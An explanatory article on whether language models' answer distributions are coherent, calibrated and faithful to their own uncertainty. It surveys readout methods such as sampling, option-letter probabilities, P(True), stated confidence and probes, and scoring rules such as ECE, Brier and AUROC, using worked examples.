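# Do language models' answer distributions track the truth? Calibration, own-answer uncertainty, and use in decoding and abstention

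## What an answer distribution is, and what it can be tested for

A language model's answer distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to the different possible answers to one question. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by drawing each piece at random from a computed list of probabilities, so a model can give different answers when asked the same question many times. Readers can't tell from a single reply whether the model would give the same answer again, but they can estimate how likely that is from the spread of answers over many attempts. The spread may also carry information about which answer is true, depending on the kind of model.

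Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" in 20 separate conversations and answers Sydney 12 times, Canberra 7 times and Melbourne once. (These figures are invented.) Its answer distribution is then 0.60 for Sydney, 0.35 for Canberra and 0.05 for Melbourne. The top answer, meaning the one with the highest probability, is Sydney, and the model's confidence in it is 0.60, although the correct answer is Canberra.

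### From tokens to answers

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score $s(w)$ for every token $w$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_T(w)=\frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'}e^{s(w')/T}}$$

Sampling means drawing one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating until the reply ends. $T$ is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. At $T=1$ the draws follow the probabilities the model learned. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the likeliest tokens, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. If each of the three city names were a single token and the reply contained nothing else, probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 at $T=1$ would become about 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01 at $T=0.5$, and about 0.49, 0.37 and 0.14 at $T=2$. As $T$ approaches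 zero, the highest-scoring token is drawn every time (greedy decoding), and the reply would be Sydney all 20 times. Because the same model gives different answer distributions at different temperatures, an answer distribution is only meaningful if its temperature is known.

A model learns its probabilities in one or two stages of training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant by adjusting it on instructions, preferences or rewards. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that the confidences of base models giving short answers matched their accuracy well, while those of post-trained models often did not.

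A whole reply usually has several tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before. That is still a probability for a string of characters. "Sydney", "It's Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" are three strings and one answer. An answer class collects all the wordings that give the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues write the step from strings to answers with a function $B$ that takes a question $x$ and a reply $z$ and returns the class of the reply. The probability of class $k$ is then

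$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k}p(z\mid x)$$

The probability of Sydney is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that give Sydney as the answer. Adding them up can change which answer ranks first. Suppose Sydney's 0.60 consists of three wordings with probabilities 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and Canberra's 0.35 consists of two wordings with probabilities 0.30 and 0.05. The most probable single reply then names Canberra, although Sydney is the most probable answer.

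There are too many possible strings to compute the sum, so in practice people estimate it. *Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) samples replies, maps each one to its class and takes the shares, as in the Australian example. Other procedures exist, such as asking the model to state a percentage. Twenty replies give a rough estimate. The standard error of a share of 0.60 is $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/20}\approx0.11$, so a model that answers Sydney 12 times in 20 may well have a true probability of 0.5 or 0.7 of giving that answer. The examples below ignore this error and treat 0.60 as exact.

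Someone also has to choose the classes. For a model that grades other texts, Tomov and colleagues map "Definitely a five" to the number 5. For a model that can use outside software, they sort replies into calling a tool, requesting more information and abstaining. Sorting the 20 Australian replies into just "Canberra" and "anything else" would give (0.35, 0.65). The choice of classes can change whether a model passes a test.

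### What "belief" means here

In AI research, a belief state is a compact summary of the information a system has about its surroundings. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, note that it can be a set of facts or a probability distribution over possible worlds. An answer distribution is a simple case of the second kind, in which the worlds differ only in the answer to one question. Calling it a belief means that the model has a probability assignment from which an observer can predict its behaviour, and implies nothing about inner experience.

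*Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model's built-in probabilities concern the next token, not how strongly the model believes anything, so a further definition has to connect the two. The 0.60 for Sydney is how likely the model is to answer "Sydney" when someone asks this question. We can call it a degree of belief if it also predicts what the model does when someone asks differently.

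Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models, using 500 cases in three domains. The tasks were screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they gave the model 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. They then inferred a single number between 0 and 1 from some of the replies and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out replies correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. Weaker models did much worse. All the cases had just two possible states, so the result doesn't directly cover a three-way split like the Australian one. Smolin and Wilder also grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still decline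 to use the word "belief".

They also had two models write several different pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning preceded the question. An answer distribution therefore depends on the text already in the model's context as well as on the model, so it can be too simple to speak of *the* belief of a model.

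### Coherence

We can compare a model's answer distribution with itself, with the world, or with the model's own uncertainty, and the three comparisons can give different results. The first comparison tests coherence, which is whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other under the rules of probability.

The Australian distribution passes this test. Its entries are not negative and sum to 1, the probability of "Sydney or Canberra" is 0.95, and the probability of "not Sydney" is 0.40. Any 20 replies would pass, because their shares always add up to 1. A model can fail only when the probabilities come from different questions. If the same model answered yes to "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" 80% of the time and yes to the same question about Canberra 70% of the time, it would be giving a total probability of 1.5 to two answers that can't both be true.

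A model's decisions can be checked in a similar way. Anyone who maximises expected value would use the same threshold whether told to act when the probability exceeds one third, offered a bet that wins two points or loses one, or told that a miss is penalised twice as much as a false alarm. Smolin and Wilder found that the weaker models' thresholds changed with the wording, and were often higher when the action was a bet. They note that risk aversion would also explain the higher thresholds for bets. The threshold of GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined closely, changed very little.

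None of this involves looking anything up. A model that answered Sydney 20 times out of 20 would be perfectly coherent.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. On the question about Australia, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.35 and a wrong answer 0.60. Calibration can only be tested over many predictions, so this one result doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated, just as one dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 60% chance of rain. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, trace calibration to meteorology and reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. It rained after 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts that put the chance of rain between 40 and 49%, so the forecaster's probabilities were slightly too low in that range.

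We can test calibration by collecting 100 questions on which the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.60. If 60 of those answers are right, the model is calibrated at that level, and the Australia error is one of the 40 expected misses. If only 35 are right, the model is overconfident.

The usual formal version is confidence calibration. Let $X$ be a question drawn from some set, $Y$ its true answer, $\hat Y$ the model's top answer and $C$ the confidence in it. The model is confidence-calibrated if

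$$P(Y=\hat Y\mid C=\alpha)=\alpha\quad\text{for every }\alpha$$

That is, among all questions on which the top answer has probability $\alpha$, a share $\alpha$ of the top answers is right. The lower-ranked answers play no part. Distribution calibration brings them in:

$$P(Y=k\mid \pi_X=q)=q_k\quad\text{for every class }k\text{ and every distribution }q$$

For this test, one collects all the questions on which the model gives the same distribution $q$, and each answer must be right as often as the probability $q$ assigns it. Open questions have different candidate answers, so it is natural to identify answers by their rank, from most to least probable. Among questions with the distribution (0.60, 0.35, 0.05), the first answer should then be right 60% of the time, the second 35% and the third 5%.

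The gap between the two definitions can be large. Imagine 100 questions with that same distribution, on which the first answer is right 60 times, the second 5 times and the third 35 times. Confidence calibration is perfect. But if someone learns that the top answer is wrong and falls back on the second, the model's distribution gives that answer a probability of $0.35/0.40$, about 88%, while it is right in only 5 of the 40 remaining cases, about 13%. Silva Filho and colleagues complain that authors don't always notice how much weaker confidence calibration is.

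People test the weaker property, confidence calibration, because it takes less data. Checking it in steps of 0.1 takes at most ten groups of questions. Checking distribution calibration in the same steps takes one group for every possible distribution, which is 66 groups for three answers and 92,378 for ten. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) describes it as folklore that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of classes. Most claims that a language model "is calibrated" are therefore best read as claims about top answers only.

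### Which questions, and what calibration leaves out

Calibration is a property of a model on a set of questions, not of a single answer. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that the standard definitions hold on average over inputs that look alike to the model and do not guarantee anything about a particular input. Suppose our model gives its top answer a probability of 0.60 on each of 100 questions about capitals and gets 60 right, and that all 40 misses concern countries like Australia, Canada and Turkey, where it names the largest city. The model is calibrated at 0.60 on the full list, but on those 40 questions alone it is wrong every time at the same confidence, so a calibration result means almost nothing without its question set. The result also depends on the temperature. If all 100 distributions were the same as the one for Australia,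 lowering $T$ to 0.5 would raise the confidence to 0.74 and leave the number of right answers at 60.

Calibration is also different from accuracy, the share of top answers that are right, and from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Three imaginary models, each with 60 right top answers out of 100, show the difference:

| Model | Confidence of its right answers | Confidence of its wrong answers | Calibrated? | Discrimination |
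|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 at 0.60 | 40 at 0.60 | Yes | None |
| B | 60 at 0.60 | 40 at 0.40 | No | Perfect |
| C | 45 at 0.90, 15 at 0.30 | 5 at 0.90, 35 at 0.30 | Yes | Good |

Model A's probabilities match its accuracy on average but are useless for deciding which answers to double-check. Model B's probabilities are wrong, since every answer it gives 0.60 is right and every answer it gives 0.40 is wrong, but anyone who knew this could sort its answers perfectly. A numerical score can combine these two properties, matching accuracy and separating right answers from wrong ones, or keep them apart, so it helps to know which a given score does.

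### Fidelity to the model's own uncertainty

The last test, again, doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, only on whether the model's wording matches the spread of its replies. Suppose the model tells a user without hedging that the capital of Australia is Sydney, though eight of its 20 replies named another city. The wording conveys more certainty than the replies support, which would be just as much of a fault if Sydney were the capital.

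Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, measure the mismatch with a score from earlier work. Confidence in an assertion is the share of sampled replies that don't contradict it, here 0.60. Decisiveness is how certain the wording sounds, here 1. The score is 1 minus the absolute difference between them, so the flat statement gets $1-|1-0.60|=0.60$. They pair "likely" with confidences between 0.55 and 0.70, based on studies of how people understand such words. "It is likely that the capital is Sydney" is therefore faithful to this model's confidence even though it is false, while "The capital is certainly Canberra" would be true but unfaithful.

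Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, want a reply to describe the whole distribution, including the less likely answers and roughly how probable each answer is. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, set a less demanding standard, under which a model may use "perhaps" in a way no human would, as long as it consistently uses the word for a stable level of confidence. Both studies, like that of Eikema and colleagues, assume that variation among repeated samples measures the model's own uncertainty, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

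Stated confidence can have either fidelity or calibration without the other. The hedged statement about Sydney is faithful whether or not the model's answers at 0.60 turn out right 60% of the time. A model that is right on 60% of a set of questions could attach "I'm 60% sure" to every reply, whether its 20 samples all agree or scatter over five cities. Its stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated on that set, but the user could learn nothing from it about how the model's answers vary.

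## How the distribution is read out of a model

All the tests above start from a number, such as 0.60, read out of the model. Five readouts are in common use. Asking the same question many times and asking the model for a percentage require only a chat window. Reading the probabilities of option letters, or of the word "True", requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. A probe requires the model's internal activations and labeled examples. The five readouts can give different confidences for the same answer, so a confidence means little unless we know which readout produced it.

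### Probabilities of option letters

The readout that needs the least compute takes one pass through the model, but it works only for multiple choice. The prompt contains a question with labelled options, such as A for Canberra, B for Sydney and C for Melbourne, and a request for one letter. The tester reads the probability of each letter as the next token, adding together variants such as "A" with and without a leading space, then divides each letter's probability by the total for all the letters to get a distribution over the options. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), this is the default way of scoring MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models.

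Dividing each letter's probability by the total for all four can hide that the model has become unlikely to answer with a letter. In a test on 60 questions from the same paper, the four letters together held 0.599 of the probability at the answer position. After further training on a corpus called ChemPile, they held 0.135, because the model had become more likely to begin a sentence of prose. The normalised letter probabilities still sum to 1, but they now describe a small part of the model's distribution at that position.

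Models also prefer certain answer positions. The system in *PageRecall* (2026) answered 50 questions and chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly. This preference was not visible in its accuracy, which was 84%. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) isolated the preference by showing models the four options of Ukrainian judicial exam questions without the question. Llama 3.1 8B chose A on 92% of the items. The cause may differ between models. Ovcharov cites work from 2024 that traced the preference in 20 models to extra probability on the letter tokens, but in Ovcharov's tests, the models avoided the first option almost as much when digits or Cyrillic characters replaced the letters, which suggests that position matters too.

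Combining a model's answers across different orders of the options can remove its preference for a particular slot. Suppose a model would favor Sydney over Canberra by 3 to 2 on content alone, but doubles the odds of whichever option is at A. With Canberra at A, the odds become 3 to 4, and Canberra gets a probability of 0.57. With Sydney at A, they become 6 to 2, and Sydney gets 0.75. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root gives $\sqrt{(3/4)\times(6/2)}=1.5$, which is the original 3 to 2. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* does the equivalent by summing log-probabilities over all rotations of the options. The preference cancels exactly only if it is equally strong whatever text is in the slot. *PageRecall* instead takes a majority vote over three orders, which raised accuracy on a development set from 85.4% to 90.2%, but only two answers changed.

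Reordering the options does not remove clues to the answer in the options themselves. Ovcharov removed the items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually guess without the question, and GPT-5.6 still chose the right option on 51.5% of the rest with the question hidden. A letter can therefore get a high probability because its option looks plausible by itself.

For open questions, an answer's score comes from the probabilities of its tokens. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) multiplies these probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean instead, so that long answers don't score lower merely for being long.

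### Repeated sampling

Here the tester submits only the question, $n$ times in separate conversations, and calculates the share of replies in each answer class, as in the Australian example. This method can find answers nobody thought to list, but it requires $n$ replies instead of one.

With 20 samples and a true share of 0.60, the standard error is about 0.11, so the measured share will usually fall between 0.38 and 0.82. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 2,400 samples.

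If a model's confidence is measured as the share of samples that give its most common answer, the estimate is biased upward. For example, if a model gives two answers with probability 0.50 each, one will usually appear more often by chance in 20 samples, and its share will average 0.59. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, avoid this by choosing the answer on one half of the samples and measuring its share on the other half. In the example, that share averages 0.50. When the true probabilities are unequal, this estimate is biased downward, because the first half sometimes selects a less likely answer. With 50 samples per question, the correction was modest. For GPT-5.4 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it lowered the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy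 across groups of answers with similar confidence) from 0.198 to 0.179.

Temperature can change which answer is most probable. In the Australian example, the wordings for Sydney have probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, for a total of 0.60, and those for Canberra have 0.30 and 0.05, for a total of 0.35. If each wording were a single token, sampling at $T=0.25$ would give Canberra 0.57 and Sydney 0.43, because a low temperature favors the most probable single wording, which names Canberra. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) sampled at 0.8 and *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) sampled at 1, so a given level of agreement between samples doesn't mean the same thing in both.

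Sorting the replies is another source of error. Wang, Xiao and colleagues use GPT-5.4 to sort them. Wang and Stengel-Eskin use a small model that estimates whether one answer implies another, and they count two answers as the same if the average estimate over both directions exceeds 0.9. If a sorter treated "Sydney" and "Sydney, New South Wales" as different answers and the 12 replies split evenly between them, Canberra would lead with 7 of 20. Splitting equivalent answers makes the model look less certain than it is, while merging different ones, such as "1980" and "around 1982", makes it look more certain.

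### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The input is a question, a candidate answer that the model has usually written itself, and a request to judge whether the candidate is correct. The tester reads two next-token probabilities and computes

$$P(\text{True})=\frac{p(\text{“True”})}{p(\text{“True”})+p(\text{“False”})}$$

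Some versions use "Yes" and "No". As with option letters, the tester has to pool spelling variants, and *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the upper-case and leading-space forms of each word. The output is a confidence in one candidate. To get a distribution, the tester has to repeat the judgement for every candidate, and the results need not sum to 1.

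A model may rank answers differently when it judges them than when it writes them. Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, produce ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The candidate it was most likely to write was also the one it rated highest for only 592 of the questions.

The judgement also depends on who the answer is attributed to. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that chat models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it presents the same answer as the user's. Since P(True) normally has a model judge its own answer, this raises the measured confidence.

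### Probabilities stated in words

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number, with a prompt such as "Answer the question, then give your confidence from 0 to 100." The only computation needed outside the model is finding the number in the reply. This gives a confidence for the model's answer, or for each of several answers if the prompt asks for them.

These numbers cluster near the top of the scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on three sets of questions. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right on 85% of the questions where it did.

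Dai and Wang attribute the crowding partly to habits about number tokens. When they restricted the scale to 60–100, the models still clustered near the ceiling instead of spreading out, and the preference for round numbers persisted on odd ranges such as 0–73. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers slightly better than 0–100 in every model they tried. A tester with access to token probabilities can also avoid relying on the single printed number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model write "0." and then averages over the ten possible next digits:

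$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10}+0.05\right)$$

A model that puts probability 0.7 on the digit 9, 0.2 on 8 and 0.1 on 5 gets a confidence of 0.89. A small change in those probabilities changes the confidence, but the most likely digit would still be 9.

More seriously, the number may not reflect anything stable. Ghosh and colleagues had five small Qwen2.5 models express their confidence on the same questions in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so answering has a better expected score than passing when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. The models gave a number of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they passed in 26.8% of those cases when given the choice. The rank correlations between pairs of formats were 0.13,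 −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. Smolin and Wilder found far more consistency across prompts in highly capable models, so this instability may be partly a weakness of small ones.

### Dividing by the ratings of rival answers

P(True) and stated probabilities can both fail the coherence test, because a model that rates several incompatible answers one at a time may give them probabilities that add up to more than 1. Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute this to suggestibility, meaning that including a claim in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it, especially when the model knows little about the subject.

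Their method, DINCO, uses the excess to correct the rating. The model writes an answer and several rivals (distractors), then rates each in a separate conversation, and the method divides the answer's rating by the total. Suppose the model rates Sydney at 0.9, Canberra at 0.8 and Melbourne at 0.3. The total is 2.0, so the normalised confidences are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The full formula for an answer $c_0$ with rating $f(c_0)$ is

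$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0)=\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\;f(c_0)+\sum_{c}w(c)\,f(c)\right)}$$

The sum runs over the rivals. The weight $w(c)$ shrinks when a rival repeats another rival or doesn't contradict $c_0$. If "Canberra" and "Canberra, ACT" both appear on the list, each counts as half. The maximum leaves the rating unchanged when the total is below 1, which can happen if the model rates all the candidates as implausible. The division assumes that suggestibility inflates all the competing claims by about the same factor, so the factor cancels. If the model inflates its own answer more than the rivals, some of the overconfidence remains.

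DINCO then averages the normalised rating with the answer's share among repeated samples. For Sydney that would be $(0.45+0.60)/2=0.525$.

With Qwen3-8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, P(True) alone had an expected calibration error of 0.240. Normalisation reduced it to 0.171, and averaging in the samples reduced it to 0.097. Sampling alone had an error of 0.236 with ten samples, and using 100 barely helped. The improvement therefore comes from combining how the model judges answers with how often it writes them.

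DINCO can also change how answers rank by confidence, whereas a rescaling that turns every 0.9 into 0.7 lowers the confidences but keeps their order. DINCO divides by a different total for each question, so an answer rated 0.9 with no plausible rivals keeps its 0.9, while another answer rated 0.9 may fall to 0.45. These totals tended to be higher on questions the model got wrong. AUROC, the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, rose from 0.817 to 0.853 with normalisation and to 0.879 with the full method.

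The gains depend on the weighting, the model and the metric. Without the weights for overlapping rivals, normalisation gave a calibration error of 0.358, which is worse than no correction. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, normalisation alone gave an error of 0.084, and adding the samples raised it to 0.177. With GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, DINCO cut the error from 0.547 to 0.089, but it separated right from wrong answers no better than the probability of the answer's tokens did (AUROC 0.786 against 0.800).

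Another approach is to show the model the rival answers in the prompt. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked nine models to choose between the correct answer and three wrong ones and to give a confidence. GPT-4o's calibration error on SimpleQA fell from 0.450 to 0.037, but most of that drop came from better answers rather than lower confidence. Its accuracy rose from 35% to 73% because the correct answer was among the options. On TriviaQA, where GPT-4o was already right about 90% of the time, the error rose slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083. Someone who doesn't know the answer also can't make sure that the list includes it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin add that a model rating all the candidates together can adjust its numbers to sum to 1, which hides the inconsistency that DINCO exploits. When they had Qwen3-8B list its own guesses with probabilities in a single reply, the calibration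 error was 0.341.

### Probes, and why they disagree with outputs

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden activations, the numbers its layers compute to predict the next token. To train a typical probe, the tester feeds the model question-and-answer pairs already marked right or wrong, stores the activations $h$ at the last token, and fits weights $w$ and $b$ so that $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)})$ predicts the marks. For a new pair, the probe outputs a probability that the answer is right. Dividing each candidate answer's probability by the sum over all the candidates gives a distribution. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) lists other designs that read the activations at the first token or from every layer.

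A probe learns to predict its training labels. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether a model's samples would disagree, which is different from whether its answer is right. On factual questions, these probes became informative very early in the network. But in 9 of 11 combinations of model and question set, a classifier based only on which words appeared in the question did at least as well as the probe at that depth, so the early signal may have come from the question's wording. A simple probe can also miss information that the activations contain. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to tell from a small model's activations whether a given number appeared in a problem's reference solution. A linear probe scored 50%, which is chance, while a more flexible method reached about 76%.

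Early studies found that probes were often more accurate than the model's own answers, and some researchers concluded that models "know" the truth and say something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this on three sets of questions with GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both now long out of date. They sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the output each were. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were common on only one set, and the probe also made many errors on that set. In most other disagreements, at least one of the two was unsure. Often the output was confidently wrong where the probe was near 50%, so the probe's advantage came mainly from better calibration. In other cases, the probe and the output did better on different questions, and a weighted average of the two beat the probe alone in four of the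 six pairings of model and question set. On science questions with GPT-J, the output was right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6% and the average 90.5%.

Part of the probe's advantage also comes from training on many labelled examples, while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on correct answers, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two sets and trailed it by 1.7 on the third. A disagreement between probe and output is therefore weak evidence of a hidden belief.

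### Readouts compared on the same questions

Ghosh and colleagues compared recalibrated readings from stated confidence, probes and sampling on 842 questions. In the table, resolution measures how much accuracy differs between answers at different confidence levels. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

| Readout | Calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
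|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in words | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling, 10 replies | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the lowest calibration error because recalibration moved nearly all of its values close to 28%, the average accuracy. Those values are roughly right on average but give little information about any one answer. Sampling has twice the resolution of stated confidence and the best overall score, but it takes about ten times as much compute.

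Those models had at most 7 billion parameters, but larger commercial ones show a similar pattern. Wang, Xiao and colleagues compared sampling with stated confidence on five of them, using three question sets. Sampling with the held-out correction had the lower calibration error in 12 of 15 cases. The clearest exception was Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA. Its most frequent answer made up about 84% of its samples on average, but only 48% of its answers were right, and its stated confidence was closer to that accuracy. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* tested two small models on science questions and found that P(True) did better than option likelihoods. P(True) lowered Phi-2's calibration error from 0.13 to between 0.06 and 0.08, but the error for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model stayed above 0.3 with both methods.

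The ranking of readouts can change with the prompt. Kim and Kang kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and varied only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. Across five models and four question sets, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token probability scored 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer, so which readout was better depended on the prompt. The average token probability of the same answers rose from 0.149 to 0.732, so a rule such as "accept anything above 0.5" would reject most answers after the bare question and accept most of them after the original prompt.

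## How the distribution is scored against known answers

Once a readout has given every answer a confidence, a tester can mark the answers against a key and compare the confidence with the share that are right. If a model gives ten answers, each with a confidence of 0.80, and six are right, the share is 0.60 and the gap is 0.20. The common scores differ in how they combine such gaps over many answers and in whether they also reflect discrimination.

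### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of answers that are right on the vertical axis. The ten answers make one point, at a confidence of 0.80 and a share of 0.60. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. Real confidences take many values, so the tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and plots one point per bin.

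The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin counting in proportion to its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b-c_b\rvert$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, $c_b$ is their average confidence, and $a_b$ is the fraction of them that are correct. The ten answers all fall in one bin, so their ECE is $|0.60-0.80|=0.20$.

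The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose 50 answers have a confidence of 0.79 and 45 of them are right, while another 50 have a confidence of 0.81 and 35 are right. If 0.80 separates two bins, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.11 in each, and the ECE is 0.11. If a single bin runs from 0.75 to 0.85, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.80, and the ECE is 0.

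The smoothed version does without bins. At each point $t$ on the confidence scale, it averages the differences between outcome $y_i$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and confidence $c_i$, with most weight on answers whose confidence is near $t$:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma=\int_0^1\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}K_\sigma(t,c_i)\,(y_i-c_i)\right|dt$$

$K_\sigma$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, adjusted at the ends of the scale so that its area is always 1. Usually, $\sigma$ is chosen to equal the resulting error. For the ten answers, the smoothed error is again 0.20. For the 100 answers near 0.80, it is about 0.03, because the underconfident and overconfident answers are close enough together to mostly cancel. Small changes in the confidences no longer make the error jump.

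### The Brier score and what recalibration can remove

In the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, each of the six right answers contributes $(0.80-1)^2=0.04$ and each of the four wrong ones $0.80^2=0.64$, which gives $(6\times0.04+4\times0.64)/10=0.28$. When all the answers share one confidence $c$ and a share $a$ is right, the score splits into two parts:

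$$\text{Brier}=(c-a)^2+a(1-a)=0.04+0.24$$

The 0.04 comes from miscalibration, and a tester can remove it by changing every 0.80 to 0.60. The 0.24 would remain. All ten answers started with the same number, so any recalibration map gives them all the same new one, which still doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

With several levels of confidence, the split has three terms. If $\bar a$ is the overall accuracy and each group $k$ holds the answers at one confidence level,

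$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Resolution is large when accuracy differs a lot between confidence levels. The ten answers form one group, so their resolution is zero. The uncertainty term depends only on how often the model is right.

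The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probabilities. If an answer is right with probability 0.6 and the model reports $r$, the expected score is $0.24+(r-0.6)^2$, which is lowest at $r=0.6$. The absolute difference doesn't have this property. Its expected value is $0.6-0.2r$, which is lowest at $r=1$, so a forecaster would do best to claim certainty.

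The logarithmic score is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The ten answers score $-(6\ln0.8+4\ln0.2)/10\approx0.78$, and recalibrating them to 0.60 reduces this to 0.67. The two scores differ most on confident errors. A wrong answer given a probability of 0.99 scores 0.98 on the Brier score, where the maximum is 1, and 4.6 on the logarithmic score, which has no maximum. If all 20 samples agree on a wrong answer, their share is 1 and the logarithmic score is infinite, so a tester has to keep sample shares slightly below 1 before using it.

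Both rules can also score a whole distribution. With Sydney at 0.60, Canberra (the correct answer) at 0.35 and Melbourne at 0.05, the logarithmic score is $-\ln0.35\approx1.05$. The many-answer Brier score sums the squared differences for all three cities, $0.60^2+(0.35-1)^2+0.05^2\approx0.79$. Swapping the probabilities of Canberra and Melbourne would worsen these scores to 3.00 and 1.39, but would not change a score based on the top answer alone.

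### Discrimination, and why a single number is not enough

AUROC measures discrimination as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. The ten answers at 0.80 all tie, so their AUROC is 0.50, the same as for random confidences. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged.

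We can now score the three imaginary models from the discussion of calibration, each of which answered 60 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gives every answer a probability of 0.60, while Model B gives its right answers 0.60 and its wrong ones 0.40. Model C gives half its answers 0.90 and the other half 0.30, and is calibrated at both levels.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
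|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

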